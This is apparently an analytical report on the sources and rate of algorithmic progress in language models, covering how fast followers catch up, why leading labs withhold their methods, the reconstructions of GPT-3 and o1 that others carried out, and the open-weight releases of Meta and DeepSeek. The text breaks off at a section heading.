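Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much extra compute each version needed. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM (the older network that reads text word by word) cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7.

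The team found much larger gains when it compared LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate gains that grow with scale. In his example, a mixture of experts might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

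Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Other advances, including mixtures of experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up instead of multiplying. If the estimate is right, most of the efficiency that language models gained in that decade came from two papers anyone could read. But the size of the gain depended on how much computation a developer used. At 10¹⁶ operations, the scale of a very small experiment, the same decade of research may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20.

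The figure of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest transformer in them had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the table. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large models because compute was growing. With less compute, they might have put the same effort into methods for small models.

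Because some gains grow with scale, any yearly rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach's team imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary transformers, because each model has the same twofold advantage over them. Part of the threefold yearly gain may therefore reflect larger training runs making fuller use of the transformer, which dates from 2017.

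### What public recipes and data are worth

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the value of published work more directly. They chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

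Everything in the experiment was public, so nobody had to guess what a closed laboratory knew. The main weakness is again the experiment's small size. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 330,000 times as many operations, and recipes may matter more at that scale. Patel and Han also scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made the results noisy.

If data contributes more than design, open-weight developers share the less valuable part of what they know. Their reports describe attention methods and optimisers in detail but, as Islam and Zaman found, leave out the data that outsiders would need to repeat the pretraining. Followers get much of the benefit of data from public collections, such as those Ai2 releases with its fully open models.

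### The MIT comparison of 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate shared progress from what each developer keeps to itself. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a Hugging Face leaderboard for open-weight models. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and were corrected for lucky guesses.

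They fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50%. This scale accounts for points being harder to gain near the top. "Period" is the advantage of models released at a certain time, whoever made them, and "developer" is the advantage of models from one company. The remainder is whatever sets a single model apart, such as unusual finetuning.

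Tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score of 50% to 69%. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first, October 2022 to September 2023. The equivalent increase in compute is

10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5

so shared progress was worth 7.5 times as much compute. It lifts a score of 50% to about 67%, or one of 80% to 89%. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, which makes the gain roughly 3.5 times a year, close to Ho's figure.

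At the frontier, the team compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise. The team also divided each model's own score among the four sources, and compute's share grew from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5. They concluded from these shares that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

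Developers also differed in efficiency. Microsoft got 61 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose private methods matter most to the dispute over open models, are about ten and nine times, but both are too uncertain to rule out no advantage. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After allowing for date and compute, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a company evidently doesn't get the same benefit from its private knowledge every time.

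Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer is unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute than its competitors, and that private methods matter more for lowering the cost of smaller models.

### Why common knowledge seems unimportant

The team also estimated how much of the difference between models each factor explains. They added compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation. Shared progress explained 3% to 10%, depending on which models they included.

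Knowledge that everyone has can't explain why one model beats another, so this doesn't show that published research hardly matters. Suppose two developers both adopt a published method that makes compute a hundred times as effective, and one has a hundred times as much compute as the other. By the MIT equation, they might score 40% and 76%. Compute explains the whole difference, but without the published method they would have scored 12% and 40%.

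The 7.5-fold gain also covers only changes between the first and last periods. Backpropagation, Adam, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule were all public before the data begin, so their value is part of the equation's constant and can't be measured separately.

The 7.5 is also not purely a measure of publication. Models from the same period may have improved together because their developers read the same papers, trained on answers from the same closed product, or let test questions slip into their data. The figure can also understate the role of publication, because a published method that only some companies use well will look like a private advantage.

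### Weak points in the MIT estimate

The figure for shared progress depends heavily on which models go into the calculation. The last column below applies the team's formula to the coefficients in their appendix:

| Models | Number | Effect of tenfold compute | Effect of the last period | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold |
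| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold |

The gains of 2.2 and 1.7 are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The figure of 51 comes from 61 models, and for many of the closed ones the team could only guess at the compute from outside. The team put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, compute's contribution to the frontier gain falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

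The team repeated the analysis without such guesses to check whether the result depended on them. DeepSeek-V3 was then the best model, scoring 73.2%, and compute still seemed to provide most of the improvement since Llama 2, adding 1.5 to the log-odds. But the appendix gives V3's training compute as 10^25.8 operations, which is what 6ND yields if N includes all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-eighteenth as many.

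With that correction, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2, which by the team's own coefficient accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds. The 0.5 is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the coefficient. Still, the check no longer shows that compute drove the improvement. The miscount attributes savings from V3's design to compute, though much of that design came from published work. It probably also helps explain why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

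Distillation causes a similar problem for the developer effect. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a company's private advantage, but they leave out the compute used to train the teacher. In one comparison, they found that the compute major developers needed to score 15% had fallen 50-fold, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B as the endpoint. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and distilling the original into the smaller one, so the count omits most of the compute used to produce it.

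Many of the 809 models also share base models. The leaderboard entries with known training data include 770 models built from only 211 base models, and each derivative gets the token count of its base. The main result comes from one benchmark, although a second analysis using competition mathematics gave broadly similar results, including an 11-fold gain from shared progress. The team left out reasoning models because it lacked data on the compute they use while answering. When it included ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. The data end in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, so they exclude most of what open-weight developers have since learned from one another about reinforcement learning.

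### Catching up gets cheaper faster

A follower mostly wants to know how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated this rate for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index of benchmark scores, Scher drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. After considering other evidence, Scher gave a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

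Alibaba's models show how such large figures arise. By the 6ND rule, Qwen2.5 72B took 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain. About seven months later, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, only about 3 billion of them active, did better on many tests after 7.1 × 10²³ operations, about one-eleventh as many. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and wrote about seven times as many tokens on the same set of tests, so some of the computation had moved from training the model to running it.

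Critics on LessWrong objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that the results vary too widely to trust. Epoch AI points out that one of Scher's levels implies a 30,000-fold fall in compute in a year, based on a handful of models. It also notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the fall over a year would be 5¹²-fold, or more than 200 million. The difference is due more to how much compute xAI had used than to a month's progress in methods. Scher reran the analysis with individual models removed and still found fast progress at most levels, and one of the sharpest critics agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catching up.

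As *The Closing Window* (2026) notes, published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year. Much of the spread arises because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Years | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and data, in small models | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Known advances, extended to large models | 2.1-fold |
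| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | All pretraining methods and data | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Gains common to all developers | About 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | Recent years | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each level | 16-fold, median |

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that all come to a threefold or fourfold improvement a year. One of them measures how fast the price of running models falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts that fall at 3.22-fold a year for open-weight models at a fixed score on hard science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A developer can lower that price by training a small model for longer, which doesn't make training any cheaper.

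### Why an old level costs less than a new one

Distillation is probably a large part of the reason. Once one model reaches a given level of performance, others can learn from its answers, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the first model. DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's BERT, kept 97% of the original's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers match existing models with less compute. It doesn't produce a new level of performance, because no model at that level exists yet to learn from.

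A follower also knows what level of performance it is aiming for and can choose its data and model size to suit. The leader has to find out whether that level is reachable, and often gets there by spending heavily on a model that isn't especially efficient.

Catch-up estimates are also based on the cheapest success among many attempts. Dozens of developers can afford to train a model that matches last year's best, while only a few can afford to attempt a new level of capability. Because efficiency varies 41-fold even within companies, at least one developer in the larger group is likely to succeed for far less than the typical cost.

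Dependence on scale should instead lower the catch-up estimates. Reaching a given level of performance takes less compute every year, and methods such as the transformer save less in small training runs than in large ones. The estimates are still high, which suggests that better data, distillation and longer reasoning account for much of the fall in compute.

A follower can benefit from a rapid fall in the compute needed to train a given model and still stay behind. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a year later a follower matches it with 10²⁵, saving 90% of the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold, the leader's next model has fifteen times the effective compute of its last, which is the one the follower has just matched.

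### Faster progress since early 2026

None of these estimates uses data from 2026, when pretraining at OpenAI seems to have sped up sharply. In November the company published the prediction error of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by 0.156 a year.

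LessWrong user gw offered a fairly mundane explanation for the jump in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with much more compute. If so, part of the jump is a delayed gain, and the pace may not last.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own capability curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He noted that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. The curve combines the effects of larger training runs, better data and better methods, so it doesn't show how much of the recent improvement open-weight developers could reproduce with published research.

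## What happens when leading developers stop publishing?

Kaplan's curve shows how fast Anthropic's models are improving but gives no method that other developers could copy. Until about 2020, the leading laboratories usually published both their results and their methods. They have since withheld more and more, but outsiders have rebuilt several of the things they withheld, so there is some evidence of how long secrecy delays followers.

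### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper on its method, but released only the smallest of four versions. It said that people might use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the others one at a time, ending with the largest in November, by which point it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had already published their own model of the same size in August. They had rebuilt OpenAI's training data from the description in the paper and trained on about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

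With GPT-3 and GPT-4 the company kept back more:

| Model | Announced | Method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Published | Released in stages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Published | Private |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Withheld | Private |
| o1 | September 2024 | A brief outline | Private |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Design, with few training details | Released |

The GPT-4 report is almost a hundred pages long, mostly on test results and safety. It leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The week it was released, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

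Google became less open at about the same time. It published the size and training compute of PaLM in a 2022 paper but left both out of its 2023 report on PaLM 2. The *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 to hold papers back until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One of its researchers told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

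### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

In 2026 Anthropic withheld evidence about its rate of progress as well as its methods. It had let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, and scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed staff.

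METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and told the investigators it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of what might slow further progress.

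A UK House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Rivals can still read the conclusion that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. That alone may help a company decide whether to spend heavily on automating its research.

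### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the number and width of the layers, the mixture of training data and the length of the training run, so anyone with enough money could try to reproduce the model. The table lists the best-known open attempts. The last column gives the share of passages in the LAMBADA test whose final word the model predicted correctly. Different groups ran these tests, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

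| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters, billions | Training compute | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76% |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 | 1.5 × 10²² | 70% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 | 5.7 × 10²² | 72% |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 75% |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 67% |

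EleutherAI's volunteers depended on donated computing and never had enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. Meta trained one, the largest of its OPT models, and published the log of the training run along with it. Engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, mostly because hardware kept failing. Meta gave the model only to researchers who applied. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers organised by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM took more compute to train than GPT-3 but did worse on this English test, largely because BigScience spread the training over 46 languages.

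Outsiders had GPT-3's method from the first day but waited two years for OPT, a model of the same size. Companies with money moved faster. AI21 Labs in Israel was selling access to a 178-billion-parameter model by August 2021. The delay mattered because by the time OPT came out, OpenAI's customers were using newer versions that followed instructions much better. In February 2023, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the original GPT-3 on most tests. It had needed only a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, partly because of DeepMind's published scaling rule.

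OpenAI published almost nothing about GPT-4's design, yet Meta released a downloadable model of roughly equal ability, Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. This counts against the idea that secrecy keeps a leader ahead. The secrecy presumably did not help Meta, but the success of ChatGPT had persuaded Meta and others to spend far more, and that seems to have outweighed the disadvantage of not knowing GPT-4's design.

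### AlphaFold, with and without the paper

The AlphaFold 2 case comes closer to an experiment, because biologists tried to rebuild the system first from an outline and later from the full method. Working from the outline, David Baker's laboratory built RoseTTAFold, which came within about ten points of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. In July 2021, DeepMind published its paper with a long supplement describing every component, and released code for running the model but not for training it. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University wrote its own training code, and about a year later its system, OpenFold, matched AlphaFold 2.

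Gaining the last ten points therefore seems to have required the details. But this is one case, and the teams differed in skill and computing power as well as in what they had read. Baker's laboratory might also have closed the gap on its own with another year's work.

DeepMind withheld the code for AlphaFold 3 when *Nature* published the paper in May 2024. The paper described the algorithm, but more than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting the missing code. Withholding it gave DeepMind a lead of about four months, until Chai Discovery, a start-up, released a system of similar accuracy in September. In November, DeepMind released its own code for academic use, and researchers at MIT released a fully open rival.

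### What OpenAI gave away about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It published no paper on the method, but disclosed in its announcement that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. Charts in the announcement showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising steadily with more of this training and, separately, with more time spent on each question. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the AIME mathematics contest and o1 solved 74%.

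OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but the company showed customers only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival using the ordinary service could therefore collect o1's final answers but not the full reasoning behind them.

DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Alibaba published the weights of a reasoning model the following week. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a paper on the method, and Moonshot published a report on a similar model, Kimi k1.5, the same day.

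### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without first training it to imitate worked solutions. At each step the model received 32 questions, on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 answers to each. DeepSeek instructed the model to give its reasoning before its answer.

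A program then scored the answers. For mathematics, it compared the final result with the correct answer, and for programming, it ran the code on test cases. The model also received a reward for following the required format. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

The next step was to turn the scores into changes to the weights, for which DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the others to the same question:

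Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and its advantage, Aᵢ, measures how much better it did than the rest of the group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success counts for more: if only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

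Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. A positive advantage pushes ρ up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes any further gain once ρ has moved beyond a set range, so one batch can't change the model too much. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

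The clipping comes from PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO compares an answer's reward with the prediction of a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and it started to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. Its answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read.

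To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages. First, it finetuned the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. Second, it ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Third, it had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 good answers, added 200,000 examples of writing and other ordinary tasks, and finetuned the original base model on the combined set. Fourth, it ran a last round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving checkable problems and rewards from models trained to recognise helpful and harmless answers.

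DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval how often another model prefers its answers to a rival's. All figures are percentages:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After first finetuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
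| After second finetuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already scored within two points of the finished R1 in mathematics. The other training stages mainly made R1 pleasant to use, and the first of them lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which later training recovered.

### What was new in R1

Much of this had been published years earlier. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that large models solve more problems when they write out their steps. Two months later, a group from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own solutions, using the ones that reached the right answer. Salesforce used test cases to reward a programming model the same year. Ai2 described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in November 2024, when DeepSeek was presumably well into its own work.

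DeepSeek had itself introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and used it on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, whose score on a standard test rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. R1 demonstrated the method on a much larger scale. It provided the first published evidence that rewards for correct answers alone could produce long, self-correcting reasoning in a model this capable. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on rewards for each step or on tree search, both of which DeepSeek had tried and dropped.

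R1's paper still left out a good deal. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and reached 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. They reached 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, only after changing several details of the method. One change was to skip questions for which the answers in a group were all right or all wrong. They published their code and data, so other teams could build on their work.

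### What DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers

*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025, along with the reviewers' questions, one of which was whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from them. It conceded that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. It added that the data went up to July 2024, before any advanced reasoning model was public.

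Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told the journal he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used o1's answers. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work had shown that reinforcement learning could give very good results without OpenAI's data. Those attempts are good evidence that R1 didn't need o1's answers, though they can't prove that DeepSeek never used any. In DeepSeek's own experiment, an older Qwen model learned some reasoning by trial and error, which supports the same conclusion.

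### Knowing that it could be done

Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough may have a "four minute mile" effect: rivals work harder on a problem once someone has shown it can be solved. It cites reasoning models as an example, since several laboratories followed o1 with their own within months, some using much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming OpenAI built it from GPT-4o.

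The effect on DeepSeek is hard to judge. It already had the algorithm and was already training models on mathematics, so o1 can't have given it the idea of reinforcement learning. But o1's charts showed that much more of this training would improve results, and that the model should be free to write at length. Without them, a laboratory with a gain of five points on a small model might have hesitated to use its best processors for the same method. Moonshot's report supports this reading. Moonshot had the same published literature and the same hint from OpenAI, and it arrived at nearly the same method. Its researchers also rewarded correct final answers and did without tree search, rewards for single steps or a second network to judge progress.

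Ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing, however, so DeepSeek was probably far along before September. It might have released something like R1 in 2025 even if o1 had never appeared.

### Cost seems to matter more than disclosure

| Advance | What its developer first disclosed | Rebuilt as | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Full method | OPT-175B | 23 months |
| GPT-4 | Test results | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
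| AlphaFold 2 | An outline | RoseTTAFold, less accurate | 7 months |
| o1 | A brief outline | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |

The best-documented advance took the longest to match, and the delays fit the cost of each attempt better than they fit how much the leaders published. Few organisations in 2020 would spend several million dollars on a language model, whereas DeepSeek already had V3 and needed only about $294,000 of computing for the rest of R1's training. The followers also became richer and more experienced over these years, which would have shortened the later delays whatever the leaders published.

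Four cases can't settle much, and any selection would be biased toward advances that outsiders knew about and managed to repeat, as all four of these were. If OpenAI or Google has a training method that nobody else has found, it won't appear in the table. Secrecy could also hold outsiders back mainly by hiding small practical details, as the ByteDance team's trouble with GRPO suggests. Many projects would then waste experiments.

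### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Recruitment is one motive for publishing. Researchers want other people to know their work, so a company that forbids publication has to pay them more or do without them. Apple, which had been known for secrecy, told a conference in December 2016 that it would let its AI researchers publish. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that his company loses little by releasing its work openly and attracts talented people by doing so.

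Many companies make their money from something that sells better when models are cheap. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) cites Nvidia, which benefits from every new model that needs its chips. Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights and charges customers to run the models on its cloud. Meta earns its money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a free rival of similar quality takes customers from them.

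Developers also benefit from adoption, since people who have learned to use one company's tools tend to stay with them. In a theoretical study of the market, Xu and colleagues work out when this makes openness profitable. They consider a developer that sells a model to a company, which adapts it for its own customers. The developer expects a competitor to arrive later. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt now, but it also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt.

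The developer's best disclosure policy depends on how much the customer learns about the first model by using it. If the customer learns little, the developer can't keep the customer, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer learns more, the developer can keep the customer by disclosing less, which makes switching harder. If the customer learns even more, that experience is enough to keep the customer from switching, and the developer can lower the fee and disclose more again, though not everything. In this last case, a law requiring full openness could backfire, because the developer would give up on keeping the customer and raise its price.

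The model covers help for customers, such as weights, tools and documentation, but includes little about research papers, which mostly help competitors. It does help explain why the same company might open, close and open again without changing its principles. Competitors' choices also matter. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek's success when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

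### Meta closes and reopens

Meta had been the best-known advocate of open weights since LLaMA, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for them at length in July 2024. After Llama 4 disappointed people in April 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work and hired new researchers on high pay. Their first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 18 for the better of the two Llama 4 models. Meta said changes to the architecture, optimisation and data had let it match that Llama model with less than a tenth of the compute.

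In August Meta began releasing open models again with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card and has a licence allowing almost any use (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta trained it by distillation from Muse Spark, according to Nolan (2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), so it depends on a closed model that Meta also owns. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States should compete with Chinese open models instead of restricting them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. Nolan suggests more ordinary motives too, including the wish to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support.

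Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not done so when it launched version 1.3 on 2 September, and it would not say whether it would ever publish those weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Constantin notes that European law does little to encourage openness, because the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most capable ones.

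Meta released the promised weights on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, under a licence that restricts commercial use. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a clear margin and thought that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between American open models and the best Chinese ones.

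Judging by this release, Meta has returned to open weights more fully than to open research. Other developers can read the architecture from the released files. Meta's announcement explains how to run and customise the model, but not how the company chose its data or ran the training, which may be where much of the tenfold saving came from.

### The July letter

The industry's main statement on the subject, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the same distinction without drawing attention to it. The letter is dated 24 July, and 235 companies had signed it when Willison summarised it in August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). It argues that open weights reduce costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data, but concedes that a developer can't recall weights after release. It also defends distillation as a normal technique,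 while accepting that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a real concern.

The signatories want the government to fund computing and shared datasets, and to avoid premature restrictions. None promises to publish a training method, or even a model. That may be why Google and OpenAI, which both keep their best models closed, could sign.

Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. Anthropic wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios attributes the split to how the companies earn their money, but that explanation fits only Nvidia and Anthropic, not OpenAI.

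## Do followers merely build on leaders?

The companies that signed the July letter want open-weight models to spread, but they didn't address how much the developers of those models invent themselves. Executives have argued about that since DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on X that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", and that it is extremely hard to do something new without knowing whether it will work. He didn't name DeepSeek, but the timing made it fairly obvious that he meant the company.

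### What the executives said about DeepSeek

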